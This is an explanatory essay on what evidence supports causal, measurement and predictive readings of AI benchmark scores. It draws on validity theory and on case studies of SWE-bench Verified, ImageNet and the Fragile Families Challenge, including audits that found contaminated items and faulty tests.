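# What evidence supports causal, measurement and predictive readings of AI benchmark results

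## What a benchmark score is and three ways to read it

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare AI systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) traces the practice to a funding problem. The US defence research agency DARPA had paid for ambitious AI projects since the 1960s and found it hard to tell which of them were making progress. In the late 1980s it began to have every team work on the same concrete problem with the same public data, and it judged the resulting systems on data the teams had not seen.

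Developers now publish benchmark scores in launch announcements, and customers use them to choose models. As Reuel points out in the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators of whether a model poses systemic risk. In each of these uses, people take a score as evidence of what made a model good, how much of some ability it has, or how it will perform in real work. These are different claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

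### An example: 60% on SWE-bench Verified

Suppose that a language model, a program that generates text and computer code, scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce human-written fixes, or the exact wording of problem descriptions, for some of the tasks. OpenAI stopped publishing scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. The benchmark is still useful as an illustration because its makers documented every part of it.

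The tasks, or items, began as issues, which are bug reports and feature requests that users posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular open-source Python projects. They selected accepted changes that resolved an issue and altered the project's tests. Then they ran those tests and kept only the changes with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. That left 2,294 items, of which the best model at the time resolved 1.96%. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the items for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and OpenAI chose the final 500 from those that passed.

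The system receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and has to edit the code without seeing the tests. An item counts as resolved only if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do. Each item scores one or zero, with no partial credit, so a score of 60% means the system resolved 300 items.

A language model cannot open files or run programs unaided, so the tester has to supply a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, limits and code through which the model takes the test. Programmers often call the part that operates the model a scaffold. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks independently, describes its harness on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. The harness provides tools for running commands and editing files, caps how much text a model may process on each item, and blocks network access. It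 also deletes the later history of each project, where the model could otherwise look up the human solution. Sixteen of the 500 items do not run reliably on Epoch AI's machines, so its scores cover only the other 484.

Such choices can matter as much as the model. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier selection of items, with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. Epoch AI estimates that switching scaffolds changes scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. For this reason, Truong and Koyejo (2025), in the textbook *AI Measurement Science*, treat the combination of model and scaffold as the thing under test. Strictly speaking, the 60% is the score of a model with a particular scaffold, although headlines credit it to the model alone.

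A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by score. Rankings have the same difficulty, and adjusting for "good" and "bad" harnesses does not remove it, because a harness may suit one model and hamper another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a statistical model to 29,923 results from 54 AI models and 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. The statistical model has one term for how well an AI model suits a particular benchmark and another for how well it suits a particular scaffold on that benchmark. Either effect can reorder a leaderboard while the average quality of the AI models stays the same.

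### The narrowest reading

The most modest claim that goes beyond the raw count is that the same system would score about 60% on new items of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this step a generalisation inference. It links two quantities. The empirical error is the average error on the items in the test:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the system, xᵢ is an item, yᵢ is the standard for a correct answer, n is the number of items, and ℓ is the penalty for each answer. In the example ℓ is 0 for a resolved issue and 1 for an unresolved one, so the empirical error is 200/500, or 0.40. The expected error is the average over the whole population of items from which the test came:

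R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Nobody can observe this second quantity, since that would take an endless supply of items. The first can be used to estimate it if the test data are independent of the system (which rules out training on the test items), the items are drawn independently from the same distribution, and there are enough of them for the average to settle close to its long-run value. Weaker conditions are sometimes enough. For instance, developers can reuse a test to some degree while refining a system and still get a usable estimate, though the margin of error may grow considerably.

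SWE-bench Verified has enough items for many purposes, but its items are not independent of the models tested. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, given a task's identifier and a fragment of its description, could recall the fix, including the new line of code. The sampling condition is doubtful too. OpenAI kept as many as it could of the items that its annotators expected to take more than an hour and filled the remaining places at random, so the 500 items are not a simple random sample even of those that passed the screening. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, also found that nearly half the items come from one project, the web framework Django, and over 80% from five.

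According to the same review, about 87% of the items are bug fixes, around 90% would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and half date from 2020 or earlier. In the narrow reading, tasks of "the same kind" are therefore, at most, short, clearly described repairs to well-known Python projects.

Models can score differently on new test items even when the items are made in the same way as the originals. The best-known case is ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. In 2019 Recht and colleagues followed the original recipe to build a new version and retested older models on it. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking held. Recht's team attributed the drop to small, unintended differences in how the new pictures were assembled. A claim that one model is better than another can therefore hold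 on new items even when a claim about how well either performs does not.

### How far chance could move the score

If the three conditions hold, the size of the sampling error follows from a short calculation. For a score p on n items, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With 60% on 500 items:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.3 points, to either side of the score, from 55.7% to 64.3%. If testers drew many fresh sets of 500 items and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the expected score. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many items.

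This ±4.3-point interval is for accuracy on the wider population of items. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this generalised accuracy and distinguishes it from benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the benchmark's fixed set of items. The interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy on these 500 items, because the choice of items adds no uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty comes from variation between runs, since a model can solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next.

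Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured that variation by running each system ten times on SWE-bench Verified. In one harness, the coding model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5%, close to the example here, with single runs between 61.8% and 65.0% and a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The 2.2 points above already include this variation. Across all the set-ups, the gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Some variation remained even when the models were set to their least random mode. If each system is run only once, a reported gain of two or three points may be due entirely to chance.

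The interval omits several sources of error. It takes the harness as given, so it does not include the 11% and 15% effects of switching scaffolds. It also omits the effects of hardware. Anthropic ran another coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, under six settings for computing resources after noticing that a momentary spike in memory use could shut down an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. The formula also treats the 500 items as independent. If the clustering around Django halved the independent information, the interval would grow to about ±6.1 points. Leaked solutions and faulty tests, which can reject correct code, bias the score, and a larger test with the same defects would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

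### Three stronger readings

People almost always cite a benchmark score to support a claim that goes beyond similar test items. Reuel gives the example of a model that scored 87% on GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its developer presents the score as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. One user may take it to mean that the model can write a research paper, and another that it can help with high-school homework. These claims have little in common, though all three rest on the same score. The 60% score on SWE-bench Verified could also be used to support very different claims.

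*A new training method caused it.* This is a causal reading, which claims that a named factor, such as a training choice or access to an AI tool, produced a difference in results. The effect is the score with the method minus the score the same model would have reached without it. A single score of 60% doesn't provide that comparison. An earlier model's 50% is a weaker comparison than it seems, because developers rarely change one thing at a time. If the new model also had more training data, the data may account for the gain. Statisticians call such a factor a confounder. It affects the result and also influences, or merely accompanies, the supposed cause, which creates a misleading association between the two.

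*It measures software engineering ability.* A measurement reading is the claim that a score reflects how much of an underlying ability or tendency a system has. The ability is a construct, which means that testers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from behaviour. Defending this reading requires explaining what software engineering ability includes, showing that the items cover it, and showing that this ability, rather than something else, separates success from failure. Most engineers' jobs include design work and vague requests from colleagues, which hardly feature among the 500 items, so "ability to make small repairs in Python" would be easier to defend. In validity theory, the study of what test scores can support, validity is a property of an interpretation rather than of a test, and the same test may support one interpretation well and another badly.

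*It predicts that the model will resolve 60% of the issues at a company.* A predictive reading treats a score as a forecast of how a system will do on other tasks or in real use. The criterion is the outcome outside the test, here the share of the company's issues that the model resolves. That share may not be 60%, because the company's code is private, its issues may be less clear, and its staff decide what counts as resolved. Solutions that pass the tests may not satisfy them, which is why the research organisation METR (2026) had project maintainers review AI-written solutions. The score can still be useful if the two percentages differ. For example, if models that score 60% on the benchmark consistently resolve 25% of the company's issues, the benchmark predicts well once somebody has worked out the conversion. That requires records from the company and can't be done by studying the 500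 benchmark items alone.

### Three causal questions

All of these discussions use the word "cause", but it can mean quite different things. One causal question is what in training raised the score. Answering it requires comparing models that differ only in their training. The comparison can show that a method works without showing what the model learned from it.

Another question, which belongs to the measurement reading, is whether a finished model's answers come from the ability being tested. A model may resolve an issue because it can trace a fault through unfamiliar code or because it remembers the published fix, and it will pass the tests either way. OpenAI describes a Django item whose tests required a parameter that the problem description did not call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning drew on knowledge of Django's later release notes, where that parameter appears. To find out how much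 such knowledge contributes, a tester has to change the items or the information in them while keeping the model the same.

To find out whether giving people the system changes their results, researchers need to compare programmers who have it with similar programmers who do not, using a measure such as the hours they need or the number of faults they leave behind. A system that resolves 60% of issues unaided could save a team a great deal of time, or none if the programmers spend as long checking its work as they would have spent doing it. The benchmark tests the system without programmers, so its score is not enough to tell which would happen.

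### When one reading holds and another fails

The causal reading of a benchmark result can be right when the measurement reading is wrong. In an invented example, a developer trains ten models with a new method and ten without it, keeping everything else the same. The models trained with the method average 60% on SWE-bench Verified and the others average 50%, so the method raised the score. But the method consisted of extra training on the discussion archives of the benchmark's 12 projects, which contain many of the fixes. Both groups score 45% on newly written issues, so the ten-point gain does not show better software engineering ability.

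Another developer keeps all 500 items out of a model's training data. The model scores 60%, does equally well on new issues from unrelated Python projects, and keeps its score when testers reword the descriptions, so we can fairly credit the model with skill at repairing Python code. A bank then uses it on a payment system in COBOL, a much older programming language, where the typical request is two lines long and requires knowledge that only the staff have. The model resolves 15% of the requests. The measurement reading was right about Python repairs, even though the score was a poor predictor of the model's performance at the bank.

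In the last case, a software company has tried a dozen models on its own backlog over two years, and each model's share of issues resolved was within three points of its benchmark score. A new model scores 60% on the benchmark, so the company expects it to resolve about 60% of the backlog issues it tries, and it resolves 59%. The model's developer attributes the benchmark score to a novel training method. A year later, the developer repeats the training without that method, and the resulting model also scores 60%.

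## How validity theory connects a score to a claim

Psychologists had to defend claims about things nobody can observe, such as intelligence and anxiety, long before anyone tested a language model. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what publishers should investigate before releasing a test, and found that the profession had no adequate account of this. Two committee members, Cronbach and Meehl, then set out the idea of construct validity in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Later theorists have extended or attacked the idea.

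### Constructs and the evidence for them

Cronbach and Meehl distinguished types of validation by what the tester cares about. An employer who has applicants arrange blocks cares only whether the score predicts job performance. Other testers care about the tested behaviour itself, so they define a universe of items, such as all the words on a spelling syllabus, and sample from it. Construct validation is necessary when no outcome or universe of items fully defines the quality being measured.

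In their invented example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when somebody tells them they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear association, and 0 is none.) That number and a description of the conditions are enough for predicting sweat. But a psychologist who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. The test also correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. A test of ambition should correlate with career aims, so anxiety is the better explanation.

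Such arguments need a theory of anxiety's effects. Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that ties a construct to other constructs and to observable behaviour. When one of the network's predictions fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment, and a researcher who revises the theory needs new data to test the revision. People who disagree about the network can't rely on the same validation. If one psychologist counts only open assault as aggression and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggression will convince the first that it doesn't.

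Cronbach and Meehl also discussed coaching. A good test of intellectual functioning should register the gain when coaching improves schoolwork as well as test scores, but it is a poor measure if scores rise when coaching improves only test-taking. Training a model on published fixes for a benchmark's own items is the second kind of coaching, because it raises the model's score and nothing else.

Correlations can sometimes put limits on how much of the variation in a score reflects the construct. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose creativity by definition excludes knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the creativity test's reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity. If the same test correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for creativity,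 a tentative lower limit on the share that reflects creativity is 0.60² = 36%. Creativity would then account for between 36% and 84% of the variation, and more studies could narrow the range.

### One overall judgement

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick built on this view with a general definition of validity as a single overall judgement. He restated it in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support people's interpretations of scores and the actions they base on them. Evidence about content, outcomes and social consequences is all part of that judgement, and a tester can't pick whichever is easiest to collect and call it a separate kind of validity.

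Messick named two ways a test can go wrong. A test underrepresents the construct when it leaves out important parts of it, as SWE-bench Verified would if someone used it to measure software engineering as a whole. Scores contain construct-irrelevant variance when something other than the construct affects them. This can make a test too easy for some test-takers, as when they already know a reading passage, or too hard, as when a history exam demands unusual reading skill. In SWE-bench Verified, leaked fixes make some items too easy and faulty tests make others too hard.

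Whether such variation is a fault depends on the claim. Messick noted that if a job requires both history and reading, the exam's reading demands help predict who will do the job well, even though they undermine the exam as a measure of historical knowledge. Mixing abilities can similarly make a benchmark more useful for prediction but worse as a measurement.

The most disputed part of the definition is consequences. Messick treated harm from an inaccurate score as a measurement problem and harm from an accurate score as a problem of social policy. If an employer dismisses its programmers because a model scored well on a benchmark, the harm is a measurement problem only if the score overstated the model's ability, for example because the benchmark was contaminated.

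### Does validity belong to the test or to the claim?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a much simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid for temperature because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. On this definition, validity is a fact about the test and doesn't depend on whether anyone has evidence for it. They argued that researchers who want to establish validity should study how the attribute affects the score rather than concentrate on how the attribute relates to other attributes.

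Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treated validity as a property of the claim made from a score. The tester first lists every inference and assumption between the score and the conclusion, then examines whether each is plausible. One failed inference can undermine the conclusion even if the others hold. Kane also separated the interpretation of a score from its use. Evidence that a score reflects coding skill does not show that a company should base hiring or firing decisions on it, and the score may still reflect coding skill even if that use is rejected.

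The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose differences in reasoning ability do produce the differences in scores on a new benchmark, but nobody has checked. Borsboom and colleagues would have to call the benchmark valid, while Kane would say the claim still lacks support. The reverse can also happen. In 2024, when developers had just screened the items of SWE-bench Verified, a reader had decent grounds for taking a score as a measure of skill at repairing Python code. If leaked fixes were already producing the differences between models, the test was invalid all along by the causal definition, while by Kane's the claim had good support at first and later lost it.

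Newton, in *The importance of ideas*, a presentation for Cambridge Assessment, pointed out a problem with equating validity with justification. If someone has excellent evidence that a procedure measures badly, the argument is strong, so validity is high even though the measurement is poor. The objection is less damaging than it looks, because the strong argument supports the claim that the procedure measures badly. The testers' intended claim, that it measures well, has almost no support, and Kane's approach would reject it.

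Freiesleben and Zezulka, whose framework applies Kane's approach to benchmarks, treat that approach and the causal definition as compatible. In their view, the causal definition provides an ontology, an account of what must exist for a test to measure something, and Kane's approach provides an epistemology, an account of how people can justify believing that it does. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, had made the same proposal with Messick's approach in place of Kane's. Hood added that tests can be valid in the causal sense only if some version of scientific realism is true, roughly the view that science can describe real things that nobody can observe.

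This division suits the measurement reading of a benchmark. The claim is that models differ in some ability and that these differences produce the differences in their scores, and the argument gives reasons to believe it. The division doesn't cover prediction, because a score can forecast a company's results without measuring any single attribute. It also leaves open what evidence to collect. Cronbach and Meehl relied heavily on correlations with other tests, which Borsboom and colleagues regard as the wrong kind of evidence for validity. Borsboom and colleagues' advice is easier to follow with AI, because a tester can give the same model an altered version of an item thousands of times, while a person would remember the first version.

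### Measurement plus assumptions

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the step from score to claim as

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the assumptions and I for the inference. The symbol ∧ means "and", so the scores and the assumptions together have to imply the conclusion. The work proceeds in four steps:

1. Define the intended inference, including its scope and any constructs in it.
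2. State conditions that would make each part of the inference valid.
3. Gather evidence for and against those conditions.
4. Narrow the inference to what the evidence supports, and go through the steps again.

If a condition fails, the scores no longer establish the conclusion by that route, but it may still be true.

### ImageNet: are models getting better at classifying images?

The best models' error rate on ImageNet fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Many researchers interpreted this as progress in image classification as a whole. For that inference to be valid, the error rate has to hold for new images of the same kind (generalisation), for other benchmarks (extrapolation) and for the task of classifying images in general (conceptualisation).

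Recht's team found that models did worse on new test pictures, and attributed the drop to the pictures themselves rather than to tuning. Researchers had some reason to doubt that the models generalised, because they had used the same test pictures for years and might have tuned their models to them. The drop seemed to support that doubt, but the newer and more accurate models lost less. If tuning were the cause, the loss should have stayed the same or grown as the reuse continued.

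Extrapolation largely succeeds for rankings but fails for error rates. Kornblith and colleagues (2019) tested 16 ImageNet models on other classification tasks and found that their order stayed almost perfectly the same. Salaudeen and Hardt (2026) took six well-known learning algorithms that had improved results on ImageNet, trained them on a deliberately different dataset, ImageNot, and obtained similar gains. Absolute scores, however, dropped sharply even after small changes to the images.

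Old scores can predict how models will rank on new pictures without predicting their new scores. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on the old pictures and 79%, 67% and 55% on the new ones. Every score has fallen, but the order is the same. If s is the old score and g(s) the new one, the order stays the same whenever g(s) rises with s, while the scores stay the same only if g(s) = s. Pictures that are harder for all models in much the same way therefore change the scores but not the order. The order can change when the new items affect some models more than others. For example, if only one of two language models has seen a benchmark's answers, fresh items can reverse their order. Models with nearly equal scores can also swap places by chance.

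Conceptualisation depends more on argument than on data. ImageNet's makers drew its 1,000 categories from more than 5,000, mostly at random, and later added 90 dog breeds to make the test harder. Each picture has one official label, although about 20% could reasonably have several. To compensate, the scoring rule gives a model five guesses and counts the answer as correct if any of them matches the official label. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a model therefore gets full marks if it guesses the right breed and four unrelated things, such as a tiger and a shovel, but no marks if it names two other kinds of schnauzer and several objects in the street behind the dog.

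Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at classifying images, but gives much weaker support to claims about how often they will be wrong. This evidence is enough for tracking progress in the field, but not for a hospital that needs to know a system's error rate.

### The Fragile Families Challenge: are lives unpredictable?

In 2017, sociologists used a benchmark to draw a conclusion about the world rather than about models. A long-running study had interviewed more than 4,200 families six times over 15 years, many of them unmarried parents in large American cities. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams submitted models that used these data to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and whether the household had gone through material hardship. The score was

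R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the true outcome, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the average in the training data. A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average for everybody scores 0. The best models reached 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and only 0.03 for a parent's layoff.

The scores were sound, because the organisers had kept the latest outcomes private, but they do not by themselves show that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. The rankings were fragile because all the models did about equally badly. When researchers resampled the test data, the top model for grades changed more than half the time. This hardly mattered, because the conclusion about predictability did not depend on which team won.

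Some outcomes are easier to predict. A study of people in their 40s reached an R² of 0.53 for the logarithm of hourly wages. "Life outcomes" may therefore be too varied a category for a single conclusion about predictability. The families were also poorer than average, and the children were at a volatile age.

To claim a limit on prediction, researchers must also show that the best submitted models came close to the best possible one and that the data included the relevant facts. Neither has been firmly established. It is hard to learn which variables matter from data with 12,942 variables for only 4,242 families. Lundberg and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 40 of the children and their families, focusing on teenagers whose grades the models had got wrong. One teenager did better than predicted thanks to strong support from people outside the immediate family, which the survey had not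 recorded. Other outcomes depended on events after the survey.

Predictions from the data usually available are very likely to be poor, especially for young people in marginalised groups. The same caution applies to a low AI score, because a better scaffold may raise it, as one did for GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite.

### Sorting claims and spelling out concepts

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) begins by distinguishing claims about a criterion, which people can measure directly, from claims about a construct, which they cannot. It applies the distinction to GPQA, a multiple-choice science benchmark. A claim about accuracy on similar questions requires evidence that the items cover the subject and that the results hold in the settings where people will apply them. A claim about science questions in general also requires evidence that GPQA scores predict accuracy on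 those broader questions, such as a comparison with real graduate exams.

A claim about medical diagnosis is further from what GPQA tests. It could be tested directly by checking whether models with higher GPQA scores diagnose patients more accurately. Without such data, someone defending the claim has to argue that GPQA measures scientific reasoning, that scientific reasoning is related to medical reasoning, and that medical reasoning leads to correct diagnoses. Each step needs a nomological network, and Salaudeen and colleagues note that none exists for the abilities of AI systems. A claim that GPQA measures general reasoning needs the most evidence, because a high score might reflect specialist knowledge or memorised answers.

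This approach is attractive because imperfect benchmarks can still support some claims. GPQA, for example, may be a poor measure of reasoning but still support a useful claim about how well models answer science questions.

Wallach and colleagues (2025) start from the concept instead of the score. Their scheme, as Branford and Kraft (2026) describe it in *The Benchmark Trap*, has four levels. The first is the background concept, which is everything people mean by a term such as "mathematical ability". A software engineer may want to know whether a model will calculate correctly in an application, while a cognitive scientist may want to know how its mathematics compares with a person's. The second level is the systematised concept, which is one explicit definition chosen for a purpose. The third is the measurement instrument, in this case the benchmark, and the fourth is the measurements it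 produces. Testers should settle the definition before they build the benchmark, so that they can check the benchmark against it.

For someone building a new benchmark, this order is clearly right. Most readers of a launch announcement are given a finished benchmark and a score, so it makes sense for them to ask which claims the score can support. But to make a claim about an ability, they also need an explicit definition of that ability. Without one, they can use the same word to mean different things, as the two psychologists did with aggression.

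### Is talk of abilities empty?

Some critics reject all talk of abilities in AI systems. They argue that words like "reasoning" come from descriptions of people, and either mislead or mean nothing when applied to a program that predicts text. Branford and Kraft urge scepticism about claims of human-like reasoning because the companies that promote these claims profit from them. That is a good reason to demand evidence, but we can't tell from a company's motives whether its claim is true.

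Freiesleben and Zezulka accept that human terms carry risks but defend ability claims on practical grounds. People use one model for a vast range of tasks and cannot test it on each, so they need descriptions general enough to cover untested tasks. Cronbach and Meehl had already allowed for modest constructs of this type, which summarise a cluster of behaviours and are used to predict that untested ones in the cluster will follow the same pattern. "Able to repair Python code" is testable in this sense, because failure on ordinary Python faults outside the benchmark would count against it. The claim does not imply understanding or consciousness. It would still be incomplete under the causal definition of Borsboom and colleagues, because a summary of behaviour does not show that a single attribute causes that behaviour.

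The objection to borrowing is more serious for tests designed for people. An exam can indicate a wide range of skills in people because research has shown that those who pass tend to have them. A language model may pass without those skills, and research on people cannot show whether it has them. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore agree with critics that researchers should not simply give human tests to language models. They borrow the method of validation but expect researchers to collect new evidence for the models, which is difficult because nobody yet has a good theory of how the models produce their answers.

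### What each reading requires

A causal reading doesn't have to involve a construct, but it does require a good estimate of what the same system would have scored without the named factor (statisticians call the scores with and without it potential outcomes). Getting that estimate requires a comparison free of confounders, with enough systems or repeated runs to rule out chance. A claim that a method improved an ability, and not only a score, also requires the measurement reading to hold.

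A measurement reading needs a definition of the ability, items that cover it, and evidence that differences in the ability produce the differences in scores. The items also have to relate to the ability in the same way for every model compared, which is called measurement invariance. Scores should correlate more strongly with other tests of the same ability than with tests of other abilities.

A predictive reading requires a named outcome and records of both scores and outcomes for comparable systems, users and tasks. The relation between scores and outcomes must also hold for systems outside those records, and a relation that preserves only the ranking of systems cannot be used to forecast a success rate. Where such records exist, forecasting does not require a theory of what the benchmark measures. But Cronbach and Meehl observed that counsellors often have to forecast behaviour in situations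 for which no correlation is known, and must then rely on what they know about the construct. A company that wants to give a new model work no earlier model has attempted is in the same position, so its forecast also depends on the measurement reading.

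## What reviews of benchmark questions and documentation find

A claim about an ability needs items that cover the ability, so one way to test the claim is to read the items. Specialists compare them with a definition of the construct. They check whether the items leave out parts of the construct or include irrelevant demands, the two faults Messick named, and whether the answer key has errors. Psychologists call these findings content evidence. Reviewers can also read a benchmark's documentation, where its makers explain what they meant to measure and how they chose the items.

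### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that each introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. To find them, they searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, cut these to 522, and 29 experts then selected the final 445. For each paper, the experts answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its makers' claims.

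Of the papers, 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity, including some whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. About a third compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities. Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests were used to compare results in 16.0%, so readers of the other papers have to judge for themselves whether a two-point lead could be due to chance.

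Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Many benchmarks (39%) relied at least partly on data chosen because they were easy to get, which can leave unintended gaps in what the benchmarks test. For example, the AIME, a mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it is therefore a poor guide to how the model handles larger numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks also required answers in a structured format, which a model can get wrong even when it has solved the problem.

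Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the ability they want to measure, keep unrelated demands out of the score, choose representative items, explain the limits of any reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse the models' errors, and justify their claims about what the benchmark measures. They use GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, as an example. Its makers gave their own model a calculator because slips in arithmetic could hide good reasoning. Other testers may not provide one, and Bean and colleagues would prefer models to answer with an expression that the scoring program evaluates. They consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics but want a better argument for treating it as a test of logical reasoning.

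These percentages describe what authors wrote, and a benchmark may be better than its paper suggests. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Most papers had one main reviewer. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The exact figures are uncertain, but the true value behind the reported 16% is very unlikely to be above 50%.

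### Wrong answer keys

Benchmark documentation rarely shows whether the answer keys are right. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong keys by giving 20,986 items from seven benchmarks to 114 models. On a sound item, stronger models should match the key more often than weaker ones, so if they match it less often, the key is probably wrong. GPT-5.4, using the verdicts of several strong models, classified 95% of the 200 most suspicious items as having wrong keys.

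Many of the errors came from mechanical rules for building the benchmark. In one item about business etiquette in Japan, the answer marked as better included the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Other errors arose because later benchmarks had copied answers from older ones without checking them. Some items had no single best answer.

The method also misses many wrong or debatable items. It flagged 874 items, and 81% of them, about 700, were wrong or debatable. Only 3% of the remaining items were, but there were about 18,000 of those, so the method missed roughly 550. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports a worse result for a different automated check on a benchmark of scanned documents. Human reviewers found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of the test pages, while the automated check found at most 23% of the wrong labels. The check relied on a model trained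 on the same labels, which had learned the labellers' mistakes. The human review took seven annotators about two years, so few benchmarks will get one.

A benchmark's labels can be wrong even when they all follow its labeling rule, because the rule itself can be wrong. SycophancyEval is meant to test whether models defer to users' opinions, but *Just Ask Jev* (2026) points out that the label in one part of it records only whether the answer was incorrect. A small model, Qwen3.5-2B, got 44 of 50 of these questions wrong when the user had expressed no opinion. Most of what this part counts as sycophancy in this model is therefore the model not knowing the answer.

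### OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82.

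In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description left out. For example, a solution to one task from the code-checking tool Pylint could pass only if it had a function named `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour beyond what was described. One task from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug but not the other two. These faults remained after the 2024 screening, in which three experts read every task.

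The 59.4% error rate applies to the tasks OpenAI audited, not to all of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model failed, and a strong model can fail a task because the test rejects correct solutions. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 82/500, or 16.4%. Some of those 362 may have other faults, such as tests that accept incomplete repairs, which an audit of failures is unlikely to find.

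In 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated that a smaller share of the whole benchmark, 5% to 10%, was faulty. They based this on a review of 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve, and judged 14 of the 40 invalid. Much of the difference probably comes from how strictly the reviewers judged and how long they looked, since Brand and Denain rejected only 35% of even these very hard tasks. Epoch AI, which published their estimate, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

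OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified because of these faults and the leaked fixes. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27.4% of the full set), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI therefore put the rate at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Here the filter covered the whole benchmark, so the percentages are much closer to a true error rate, although nobody reviewed the unflagged tasks in the same depth.

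### How faulty items distort a score

Let f be the share of items that are faulty, q the share of sound items that a model solves, and r the share of faulty items that it passes. Then

score = (1 − f) × q + f × r

If the 82 tasks are the only faulty ones in SWE-bench Verified, the faulty share f is 0.164. A model that solves every sound task and passes no faulty one scores 83.6%, so a record of 80.9% is only 2.7 percentage points below that limit.

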